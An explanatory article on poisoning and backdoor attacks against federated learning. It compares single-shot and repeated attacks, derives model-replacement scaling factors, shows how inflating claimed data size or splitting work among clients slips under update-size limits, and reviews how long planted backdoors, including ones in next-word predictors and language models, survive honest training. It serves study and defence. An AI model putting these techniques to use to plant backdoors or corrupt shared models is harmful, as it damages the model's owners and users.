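# Single-shot and repeated attacks by malicious clients in federated learning, and how damage depends on their number

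## What are single-shot and repeated attacks on federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends copies of the shared model, called the global model, to participants called clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the resulting change. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the global model and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but is often too private to collect. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, later uses include next-word prediction in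 Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

The server cannot see the clients' data or training, which protects their privacy but also prevents it from checking how each change was produced. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the changes. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send a change that damages the global model or teaches it something its owners do not want. The attacker may do this once through one client, or repeatedly through many clients over hundreds of rounds.

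### One round of training

A round begins when the server selects some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current global model. Each selected client then runs gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps so as to reduce its errors, and typically makes several passes over its own data. It subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference is its update. The server collects the updates and combines them by a rule that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write as follows:

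w(t+1) = w(t) + η · (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k)

Here w(t) denotes the global model's parameters in round t, and w(t+1) denotes those the server will send out next. The index k runs over the clients the server selected in round t. Client k has n_k training examples and sends the update Δ_k. The fraction is the average of these updates, weighted by each client's number of training examples. The server's learning rate, η, sets how much of this average the server applies. When η = 1, the new global model is the weighted average of the models the clients trained. McMahan and colleagues called the procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg.

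A model with one parameter is enough to show how the rule works, though real models have millions. Suppose the global model is 2.0, the server selects ten clients with equal amounts of data, and η is 1. If five clients end their training at 2.1 and five at 1.9, the updates cancel and the model stays at 2.0, which is roughly what happens late in training. If one of the clients at 2.1 instead has eleven times as many examples as each of the others, its weight rises from 10% to 55% and the model moves to 2.05.

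A malicious client can exploit that weight if the server relies on each client to count its own examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight so that none can gain influence by exaggerating its count. Other authors keep the original weights.

The learning rate is also worth checking before comparing numbers across papers, because the same value can have different effects. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the server adds up the selected clients' updates, multiplies by η and divides by the number of all participants, selected or not. The paper's image-recognition experiments had 100 participants, ten per round, and η = 1, so each round moved the global model only a tenth of the way to the average of the selected clients' models, whereas η = 1 in the formula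 above moves it the whole way.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to plain averaging, but few are used in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed fourteen platforms from industry and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the survey lists no protection against malicious updates for eleven of them. An attacker should therefore still expect the server to combine updates by weighted average.

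### Phones and hospitals

How often one client can attack depends on the kind of federated learning system. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are a million to ten billion phones or similar devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server has no identifier for recognising it if it returns. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals that jointly train a model to read medical scans. The server can identify each institution, and each can take part in every round.

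A compromised hospital, meaning one that the attacker controls wholly or through its data, can therefore attack in every round as long as it stays in the project. A single compromised phone mostly cannot, so an attacker who wants to be present in many rounds needs enough phones that the server keeps picking one by chance. Such an attack doesn't require any phone to appear twice, which matters for any defence that relies on a client's record.

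Much research simulates clients that participate far more often than a phone would but far less often than a hospital would. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues, for example, all ran experiments with 100 clients and ten per round, so each client participated about once every ten rounds.

### What attackers want and what they control

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that it appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model stays accurate on everything else. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds but labels other images correctly. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general. For example, a company might quietly degrade a competitor's model for all its users.

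Sun and colleagues regard untargeted attacks as easier to notice than targeted ones because they lower accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, disagree, at least for small losses. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't know that it would have reached 85% without the attack, and may assume 80% is the best the task allows. This argument seems right for a model attacked from the start, but it is weaker when accuracy drops suddenly.

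Attacks also differ in method. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data but leaves the training software unchanged. For example, the attacker might relabel the handwritten sevens stored on a phone as ones, and the phone then trains on the wrong labels. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and writes the update directly, for instance by reversing the sign of every number in it.

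Shejwalkar and colleagues use the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers, to explain why model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning. The function's slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so honest training code will never compute a slope of 7, however corrupt the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter any number. For the same reason, a data poisoner cannot multiply an update by ten. The closest substitute is to pad the dataset, which raises n_k, the client's number of training examples, and so increases the client's weight. However, data poisoning does not require breaking into the device, so an attacker can probably do it on more clients. Many attacks use both methods, and Zhang and colleagues classify these separately as hybrid poisoning.

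### Two attacks and three variables

In a single-shot attack, the attacker submits malicious updates in only one round. In a repeated attack, sometimes called "continuous" or "multiple-shot", the attacker does so in many rounds. Strictly, both terms describe only the number of attacked rounds, not how many compromised clients take part in each one or whether those clients scale up their updates, that is, multiply them before sending to increase their influence on the average. Chen and colleagues likewise treat attack frequency, the share of malicious clients and the scaling of updates as separate assumptions, and criticise attack research for making generous assumptions about all three.

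The one-parameter model shows how easily the three can stand in for each other. Suppose the attacker wants the value 5.0, the model is at 2.0, and the honest clients' updates cancel out. One compromised client trains its copy to 5.0 and sends the update 3.0. It has a tenth of the weight, so the global model moves by 0.3, to 2.3. There are several ways to get further:

- The client doubles its update to 6.0 before sending it, and the model lands on 2.6.
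- A second compromised client joins in the same round with another unscaled 3.0. Again the model lands on 2.6.
- The first client comes back in the next round, alone and unscaled. The gap to 5.0 is now 2.7, a tenth of that is 0.27, and the model reaches 2.57.

Anyone who saw only the final value could not say which of these had happened. (Multiplying the update by ten would take the model to 5.0 at once, which is known as model replacement.)

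In practice, the number of rounds, the number of malicious clients and the use of scaling tend to vary together. An attacker with one client and one round has to scale its update, because averaging would otherwise dilute it, while an attacker with hundreds of rounds can do without scaling. "Single-shot" has therefore come to suggest scaling, and "repeated" its absence, though neither follows from the definition. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) divides backdoor attacks into "multiple rounds with backdoored updates" and "model replacement", naming the first category after the number of rounds and the second after the method. *Coward* (2025) sorts attacks by the number of clients, into single-client and multi-client, and puts model replacement in the first group. But the literature also includes attacks that scale in every round and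 attacks in which several compromised clients scale together in one round.

### The same words for different experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call an attack "single-shot" when one attacker submits a scaled update in a single round. In their "repeated" attack, the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the clients, which submit scaled updates whenever the server selects them. If the server selects several of them in the same round, they submit updates that add up to a single malicious model. A larger fraction therefore lets the attacker attack in more rounds, but doesn't make the attack in each round stronger.

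*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a distributed backdoor, in which several clients each plant one piece of the pattern that triggers the backdoor. In its "multiple-shot" attack, every attacker sends an unscaled update in every round. The paper equates this with what Bagdasaryan and colleagues called the naive approach, which was their plain data-poisoning baseline, not their repeated attack. In the "single-shot" attack in *DBA*, each attacker sends one scaled update. With four attackers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, those updates arrived in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, so the attack took place over four separate rounds.

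In Dao and colleagues' "single-shot" attack, all malicious clients take part in one round, and each sends a scaled update. They assume the attacker controls 10% of the clients, so their set-up with 100 clients has ten attackers, which is also the number of participants in an ordinary round. Their "multi-shot" attack leaves selection to chance, but when the same paper describes earlier work, it uses "multi-shot" for attacks in which the server selects the attackers continuously.

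Shejwalkar and colleagues instead classify attacks by when the attacker poisons the compromised clients. An "offline" attacker poisons their data once, before training begins, while an "online" attacker keeps poisoning them and adapts as the model changes. An offline attack can easily be a repeated one, because a phone that keeps its mislabelled pictures will send a poisoned update every time the server selects it.

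| Work | Label | Attacked rounds | Compromised clients per attacked round | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | single-shot | one | one | yes |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | repeated | whenever the server selects a compromised client | varies; they share one malicious update | yes |
| Xie and colleagues | single-shot | one per attacker | one, in the MNIST example | yes |
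| Xie and colleagues | multiple-shot | every round | all | no |
| Dao and colleagues | single-shot | one | all | yes |
| Dao and colleagues | multi-shot | whenever the server selects a compromised client, within a set window | varies | usually not |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | offline | whenever the server selects a client with poisoned data | varies | no |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | online | whenever the server selects a compromised client | varies | the attacker sets the size |

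A difference in results between two of these labels may therefore have little to do with repetition. The "single-shot" and "multiple-shot" attacks of Xie and colleagues differ in the number of attacked rounds, but also in the number of attackers per round and the scaling. On three of their four datasets, the server's learning rate also goes from 0.1 to 1. They used the multiple-shot attack to see how easily a backdoor gets in and the single-shot attack to see how fast it fades, not to compare the two attacks with each other. It would be a mistake to attribute the difference between the two sets of curves to persistence, even though the names suggest it.

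Experiments described as "multiple-shot" can differ in ways that change the result. Xie and colleagues found the distributed backdoor stronger than the ordinary kind under their multiple-shot conditions, while Dao and colleagues found it weaker under theirs, which they attributed to the attackers no longer taking part at the same time.

Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between attackers who take part at random and a single attacker who takes part at fixed intervals. They chose the interval so that the average number of attackers per round was the same in both cases. With 30 clients per round, the single attacker took part in every round when 3.3% of all clients were compromised, and in every tenth round when 0.33% were. Attackers who took part in the same round split one update between them, so the two schedules differed mainly in their regularity.

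## How can one client take over the average in a single round?

An attacker who is present for only one round has to overcome that round's averaging, which shrinks a change of 3.0 to 0.3 in the running example. The attacker can do this by multiplying the update before sending it, and the averaging rule determines how large the multiplier has to be.

### Deriving the scaling factor

Let p be the compromised client's share of the total weight and Δ its update. Let w be the current global model and w* the model the attacker wants. The honest clients contribute H, which is the sum of their updates, each multiplied by its own share of the weight. The averaging rule then reads:

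new global model = w + η · (pΔ + H)

Setting the new global model equal to w* and solving for Δ gives:

Δ = (w* − w) / (ηp) − H / p

The first term is the change the attacker wants, multiplied by 1/(ηp). The second corrects for the honest clients' updates in the same round. An attacker usually can't compute it, because it doesn't see those updates. But as Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out, the honest updates nearly cancel once the model has almost converged. H is then close to zero, and the attacker can drop the second term.

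In the example, η is 1 and p is one tenth, so the factor is ten. The attacker wants a change of 3.0, so it sends an update of 30. If clients return models instead of updates, the compromised client returns 32 and the other nine return 2.0, so the average is (9 × 2.0 + 32) / 10 = 5.0.

Now suppose the honest clients have not quite settled and all end their training at 2.2. The average becomes (9 × 2.2 + 32) / 10 = 5.18. The attacker misses the target by 0.18, the amount the honest clients' updates moved the average. Scaling the malicious update does not magnify this error. But honest updates are large early in training, so the attacker misses by more, which is one reason the attack works best near convergence.

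An attacker who knew the other updates could avoid the miss by sending 30.2 instead of 32. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had already proved the general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, for a related setting where many machines jointly compute each training step. If the server combines the machines' vectors by any weighted sum, one malicious machine can make the result equal any chosen vector. Their proof uses the exact formula above, including the correction, and assumes an attacker who sees everything. Near convergence, an attacker can do almost as well without seeing the honest updates.

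The factor differs between servers, even where the notation looks the same. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write it as n/η, where n counts all participants, selected or not. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) also uses n/η, but there n counts only the clients whose updates the server averages. With 100 participants, ten per round and η = 1, the first formula gives 100 and the second gives 10. Each is right for its own server, because the first server moves only a tenth as far each round. In the running example, an attacker would have to send that server an update of 300 instead of 30. A low server learning rate thus makes a single-round attack more conspicuous, but it slows honest learning to the same degree.

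### Claiming more data

Since p is in the denominator, an attacker who gains weight by overstating its number of examples needs less scaling. If the compromised client claims nine times as much data as each of the others, its weight is 9/18, or one half, and the factor drops from ten to two. The client now sends an update of 6, which corresponds to a model at 8, and the global model again ends up at 5.0. The false claim also reduces the honest clients' weight, so if their models are at 2.2, the attacker misses its target by 0.10 instead of 0.18.

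More generally, a client that claims c times as much data as each other client must send an update of 3 + 27/c. As c grows, this approaches 3.0, the unscaled update.

Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested an extreme version in which a single attacker claims 10 million examples. For one dataset, MNIST, they divided the 60,000 training images among 100 clients, so the attacker held more than 99% of the weight. Accuracy quickly degraded under the weighted average. It also degraded under weighted versions of two rules designed to resist outliers, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The weighted median failed because a client with more than half of the weight always determines it.

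Their remedy is to cap the claimed sizes so that the largest tenth of the clients can never hold more than half of the total weight. Without attackers, the capped weights gave about the same accuracy as the true ones. With the cap, the median and the trimmed mean withstood attacks by 10% of the clients. A cap does not protect plain averaging, though. In the running example, one client can still send 30 even though all ten have equal weights.

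A claim of 10 million examples is easy to spot. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, considered it more practical for a client with very little data to claim an average amount. In their experiments, 20 clients took part in every round. Honest clients had 2,500 images each, while attackers had 100 but received the same weight. When eight of the 20 clients lied this way, accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server filtered out unusual updates and the attackers had not changed any labels or tampered with their updates.

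That was a repeated attack by many clients, but the same lie would also help a single-shot attacker. Suppose the compromised client in the running example has only a twenty-fifth as much data as each of the others. Its true weight is 0.44%, so it would have to scale its update by 226. If it claims to have as much data as each of the others, it again needs to scale by only ten, and its claimed count doesn't stand out.

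Even a modest exaggeration of data size can lower accuracy. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and one client reported three times its real amount of data. If all ten held equal amounts, this would raise its weight from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of FedAvg fell by 2.58%, and that of three related algorithms fell by 3.2% to 3.79%. The client trained normally on its own data, so the drop in accuracy came only from its inflated weight.

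Wu and colleagues propose that the server estimate the size of each client's dataset from its training. The total change in a client's model, divided by the learning rate and the average gradient, roughly gives the number of training steps, and each step uses a known number of examples. This exposed the dishonest client in their tests. But the client supplies both the average gradient and a correction factor used in the estimate, and an attacker who writes its own update could presumably invent these too. The experiments covered only clients that lie about their example counts.

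The simplest defense is to ignore the counts, as BackFed does. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), many other researchers also use the unweighted mean. Portnoy and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy when clients hold very different amounts of data, especially if the server also uses a median. The attacker can also still scale up its update.

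### Sharing the work

Several compromised clients can split the shift among themselves. Three of them in the same round hold 30% of the weight, so each needs to send an update of only 10, which puts its model at 12. The average is then (7 × 2.0 + 3 × 12) / 10 = 5.0.

The attackers have to coordinate. If all three send 30, the global model overshoots to 11.0. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when several clients each attempted a full replacement in one round in real networks, the gradients very often exploded, meaning they grew out of control, and training could not continue. The experimenters then divided the scaling factor by the number of attackers active in the round. An attacker who wants a working backdoor would have to do the same.

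The following table lists four ways of moving the example from 2.0 to 5.0 in one round, assuming that the honest updates cancel.

| Compromised clients in the round | Data each one claims | Combined weight | Update each one sends | Model each one returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | same as the others | 10% | 30 | 32 |
| one | nine times the others | 50% | 6 | 8 |
| three | same as the others | 30% | 10 | 12 |
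| three | nine times the others | 79% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The first attack would be easy to catch by looking for large updates, but a server that rejects any update above 8 would miss the second and fourth, which do the same damage. Such a limit is reliable only if it is close to the size of honest updates or if the server also controls the weights.

Real models have millions of parameters, so the size of an update means its norm, or length as a vector. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. If attackers also stay below 2, one with a thirtieth of the weight can shift the global model by at most 0.07, three such attackers together by at most 0.2, and one with half of the weight by at most 1.0. Whether the shift is enough to plant the backdoor depends on how far the backdoored model is from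 the current one.

That distance varies widely between backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a word-prediction model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". With a scaling factor of 80, the update had a norm of 53.3. Changing the last word to the rarer "palatable" raised the norm to 89.5, while keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the less common "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. A size limit that stops one backdoor may therefore let another through. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can disguise an update to evade a detector.

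Under secure aggregation, the server can't compare individual updates, and all four attacks in the table add the same amount to the sum it receives. A limit therefore has to apply to each update before it enters the sum. Norm clipping, for example, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed length.

### The first experiments with model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks in a paper first posted in 2018. The first was image recognition on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Besides the green cars mentioned earlier, they tried to make the model label cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall, as birds. Fewer than 65 images in the dataset showed any of these features, and only the attacker had them for training.

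The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 users was one client, and the server selected 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word.

The scaling factor was 100 in both cases. For CIFAR-10, this is the value calculated above. For Reddit, each update had a weight of one hundredth, and the server moved its model almost all the way to the average.

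The single-shot experiments had five ordinary rounds before the attack and 95 after it. Backdoor accuracy, the share of backdoor inputs on which the global model gave the attacker's answer, rose to almost 100% immediately after the attack and then declined gradually. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. On the Reddit data, the attacker could plant ten backdoors with one update, though the update vector had to be longer. Each backdoor reached at least 90% accuracy right after the attack, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

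Plain data poisoning failed in the same setting. The attacker trained on the same kind of backdoor examples but sent the update without scaling it up, so the server applied only a hundredth of the change. In the running example, that would move the model from 2.0 to 2.03.

These results show what happens once the server has selected the attacker, which would take about 833 rounds on average for a given Reddit user. The test of the image backdoors was also narrow, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three images per feature and measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. No honest client had images with the feature, so none was training the model to label such cars correctly. Sun and colleagues later gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

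Full replacement is not always necessary. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the scaling factor on the word-prediction task, backdoor accuracy reached 100% at a factor of 100 but was already high at lower factors, which have the advantage of a smaller update. Factors above 100 did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. Partial scaling probably works because a model changes its answer as soon as the attacker's word scores higher than the right one, so the shared model doesn't need to move all the way to the attacker's model. If the backdoor in the running example worked at any value above 4.0, an update of 20 would be enough.

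A server gains little by keeping η and the number of clients secret, because the attacker can succeed even with a factor far from the exact value. An attacker who gets several chances can also raise the factor each round and check whether the backdoor works.

### Wrecking the model instead

An attacker who only wants to ruin the model does not need to scale its update precisely, so it does not need to know η or its own weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues took an update that makes the model worse and multiplied it by an arbitrary huge number, such as 10^20. In the running example, that would send the global model to about 3 × 10^19, whatever the honest clients did in that round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that under plain averaging the model stopped learning as soon as the server selected a single such client.

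The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) is more optimistic and predicts that the distortion from such an attack will last only a few epochs, possibly just one. That is plausible for a moderate change to the model, which honest clients can correct through further training. It is hard to believe for parameters around 10^19, because ordinary training steps are far too small to bring the model back. But no honest client would send an update that large, so even a very generous limit on update size would stop the attack. An operator would also notice the collapse and could restore a saved copy of the model.

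Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless argue that plain averaging is safer than its reputation suggests when the clients are phones. They think an attacker could realistically control the software on at most 0.01% of devices. At that level, the attack lowered accuracy on a handwriting task by about two percentage points, from 82.3%. With 50 clients per round, only about one round in 200 would include a compromised phone.

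They compared the best accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack, so a model that reached 80% before the attack ruined it would still count as an 80% model. This measure is fair for an operator who tests every version and keeps the best one, but it understates the harm to an operator who automatically sends out the latest.

### Recent evidence on single attackers

Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat model replacement is. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a voting-based defence, takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat because the attack succeeds without noticeably lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

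Shejwalkar and colleagues agree with the sceptics about hospitals and banks. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there for a long time, because model poisoning works by repetition. Any attack that rewrites updates does require breaking in, but a single-shot backdoor needs only one round of access.

Some attackers can alter a client's model but cannot scale its update. *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) simulates one who causes hardware faults. The clients jointly adapt a publicly available image model to a new task. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as one of the clients and uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Each flipped bit changes one parameter of that client's model. The attacker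 needs neither the client's data nor control of its training software.

With ten clients and five per round, a direct version of the attack failed because averaging diluted the faults fivefold. When the researchers artificially multiplied the faults by five, the backdoor appeared, as the formula predicts for a client with a fifth of the weight. But real bit flips probably can't scale the faults this way. In one of the researchers' examples, the attacker wants to raise a parameter from 0.064 to 0.913. To do this in one round, the faulted client would have to return about 4.31, but flipping a bit can only change a parameter to one of a few fixed values.

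Vuillod and colleagues therefore spread the change over many rounds. On ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, the attacker needed 165 faults over 19 rounds in which the client took part, with at most ten faults each time. The last of these rounds was around round 54 on average. The model then misclassified 94% of the images that contained the attacker's trigger. On two other networks, the attack took 21 and 24 participations. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, it took 44 on ResNet-18, or roughly 440 rounds if the server selects clients at random. So one client can be enough, but this is not a single-shot attack, and nobody has yet carried it out on real hardware in a federated system.

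Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, used a single malicious client to make a language model reveal another client's secrets. The attacker knows the format of a record, such as a form with a social security number, but not the number itself. The malicious client trains the model to treat similar but wrong numbers as very unlikely. When an honest client then trains on the true number, the model memorises it, and the attacker can later extract it by querying the global model. The attack recovered up to 100% of the targeted secrets from language models and up to 86% from models that handle both images and text.

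Averaging dilutes this attack too, since the server multiplies the malicious client's contribution by its share of the data. The attacker can partly compensate by giving the wrong numbers more weight in its own training. But the attacker also depends on the honest client that holds the secret, and cannot control when the server selects that client.

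## How long does the effect of one attack last?

After a single-shot attack, the server keeps averaging honest updates into the poisoned model. These updates gradually erase a backdoor, even if nobody knows it is there.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare the fading of the backdoor to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose one skill while it trains only on another. In the attacked round, the model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Honest clients then train it only on the ordinary task.

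*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses a single parameter to explain how a backdoor is lost. Suppose the backdoor depends on one parameter that the attacker has raised. If the ordinary task also uses this parameter, any honest update may lower it again, so the attacker's value becomes less likely to survive with every round. If the ordinary task barely uses it, honest updates mostly leave it alone.

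In the running example, the attack has moved the model from 2.0 to 5.0, a displacement of 3.0. Suppose honest training removes 5% of the remaining displacement in each round. After t rounds the displacement is:

3.0 × 0.95^t

This gives 1.80 after ten rounds and about 0.23 after 50, when the model stands at 2.23. The displacement halves roughly every 13.5 rounds.

The backdoor stops working well before the displacement disappears. If it needs a displacement above 4.0, it lasts seven rounds and fails in the eighth. This duration depends heavily on how fast honest training removes the displacement. The backdoor lasts only one round if training removes 20% per round, but forty rounds if it removes 1%.

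An attacker who doubles the displacement by moving the model to 8.0 instead of 5.0 prolongs the effect by only 14 rounds, about the time the displacement takes to halve. Still, Xie and colleagues found that heavier scaling made backdoors last longer. On CIFAR-10, the attack's initial success barely rose once the scaling factor passed 40, but its success 90 rounds later kept improving. Heavier scaling also reduced ordinary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images in 200 categories, accuracy fell to 2.75% in the attacked round at a factor of 110, which an operator would be unlikely to miss.

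The steady 5% is only an illustration, and real decay is less regular. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then rose again with no attacker present. They explain that the attacker used a low learning rate to find a backdoored model close to the current global model, but most of the models near the backdoored one lacked the backdoor. Honest clients used a higher learning rate, which moved the global model away from the backdoored one. Because the attack had already shifted the global model in the backdoor's direction, further training tended to lead to another model that had the backdoor. An operator who tested for the backdoor during the dip could wrongly conclude that it was fading permanently.

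### Rare triggers and little-used parameters

The word-prediction model showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of its parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If few clients type the trigger sentence, few change the parameters behind the backdoor.

Some of these backdoors faded faster than others. Those with a common trigger, such as "like driving", or an uncommon final word, such as "Jeep", tended to fade sooner, though even a backdoor with both worked for more than 20 rounds after one attack. Among the image backdoors, the one triggered by a striped wall behind a car did better than the one triggered by green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures, so that honest training overwrites the backdoor sooner. All three image backdoors probably lasted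 longer because no honest client had the trigger images.

Xie and colleagues tested a similar idea with loan records. They planted one backdoor in features that mattered little for predicting a loan's status and another in features that mattered a lot. After 20 rounds, the first backdoor had a success rate of 85.72% and the second had a success rate of 0%.

Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack during which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. They ran an ordinary backdoor attack on a next-word predictor for 80 rounds, using shorter and shorter versions of a trigger phrase. The backdoor's lifespan was 78 rounds with three words, 54 with two, and 32 with one common word. A short, common trigger would do more harm because more users would set it off, but honest clients also overwrite it sooner.

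### Early and late attacks

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when in training it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor for 10,000 rounds and planted the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor at different points. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds quickly disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, honest clients' updates all push the model toward the same common patterns, so they add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect each client's peculiarities and cancel out. An attack near convergence therefore brings the model closer to the attacker's target and keeps it there longer.

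Data poisoning shows a similar pattern, though its effects can fade much faster. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested label flipping, in which compromised clients relabel one class of images as another, for example airplanes as birds. Five of 50 clients were malicious, and the server selected five clients per round for 200 rounds. When the attackers took part only before round 75, the model soon recovered and usually ended up as good as one that was never attacked. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge.

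When the attackers took part only from round 75 onward, the damage also faded quickly. The model's recall (the share of airplanes it recognised as airplanes) returned to normal as soon as the server selected fewer attackers. But the model had no time to recover from an attack in the last round, so final recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on a set of clothing images, when that round included at least one attacker than when it included none.

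Label flipping probably fades faster than most backdoors because honest clients have plenty of correctly labelled airplane images, so their training directly counteracts the attack. However, *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that although clean training on CIFAR-10 corrected poisoning confined to the first 120 rounds, later poisoning could remain effective for 30 to 50 rounds.

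A late attack can therefore succeed because the operator releases the model before honest training has repaired it. Running more rounds before release would help against label flipping, provided few attackers take part in those rounds. It would help much less against a backdoor planted when the model is near convergence.

### One shot per attacker

The distributed backdoor of Xie and colleagues is a well-known attempt to make a backdoor last longer. In the image experiments, the trigger was a pattern of white pixels split into four parts. Four compromised clients each trained on images carrying one part, and the researchers tested the global model with the whole pattern. For comparison, a single client trained on images carrying the whole pattern. All the attackers used model replacement, and the total number of altered pixels was about the same in both versions.

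On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack was complete, the distributed backdoor still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the single client's backdoor. "Single-shot" here means one shot per attacker, so the server received four scaled malicious updates over several rounds in the distributed attack but only one in the single-client attack. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dividing the trigger.

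An appendix to the paper has a fairer comparison, in which the single client also attacks four times, with a quarter of the poisoned data each time. When the researchers poisoned a smaller fraction of each training batch to achieve this, the distributed attack remained better on MNIST and the loan records, but the single client did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead gave the client a quarter of its dataset for each attack, the distributed backdoor lasted longer on all three image datasets. Dividing the trigger therefore seems to help on MNIST, but whether it helps on the harder image tasks depends on how the experimenters equalise the poison. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is still imperfect, because the single client attacks four times while each distributed attacker attacks once.

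The same experiments show how long a partial backdoor can last. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, spacing the four attacks from one to 50 rounds apart made little difference. With the longest spacing, the first client attacked 150 rounds before the last, and its attack apparently still contributed to the backdoor. On MNIST and the loan data, one interval worked best, and if the attackers waited too long between attacks, the early parts of the backdoor could fade before the last one arrived.

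*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea with a "full combination attack". This attack again divided the trigger into four parts, but gave each compromised client a different combination of one, two or three parts. There are 2^4 − 2 = 14 such combinations, so the attack needs 14 clients. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked 120 rounds after the attack.

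| Dataset | Full combination attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.52% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 79.52% | 70.72% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 57.78% | 0.95% |

This is also called a single-shot attack, although it uses 14 clients and 14 attacked rounds, while the distributed attack uses four of each. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of poisoned pixels and ran two further controls, which spread the distributed attack over 14 rounds with either four or 14 clients. They concluded that the richer combinations and the additional rounds both made the backdoor last longer, but that the effect of additional clients was unclear. Some of the advantage in the table therefore comes from attacking more often.

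### Neurotoxin and the number of attacked rounds

Zhang and colleagues treat the number of attacked rounds as a variable, AttackNum. A single-shot attack would have an AttackNum of 1, a continuous attack would have one equal to the number of training rounds, and other attacks fall in between. One compromised client takes part in each attacked round, usually alongside nine honest ones. After the last attacked round, only honest clients train the model.

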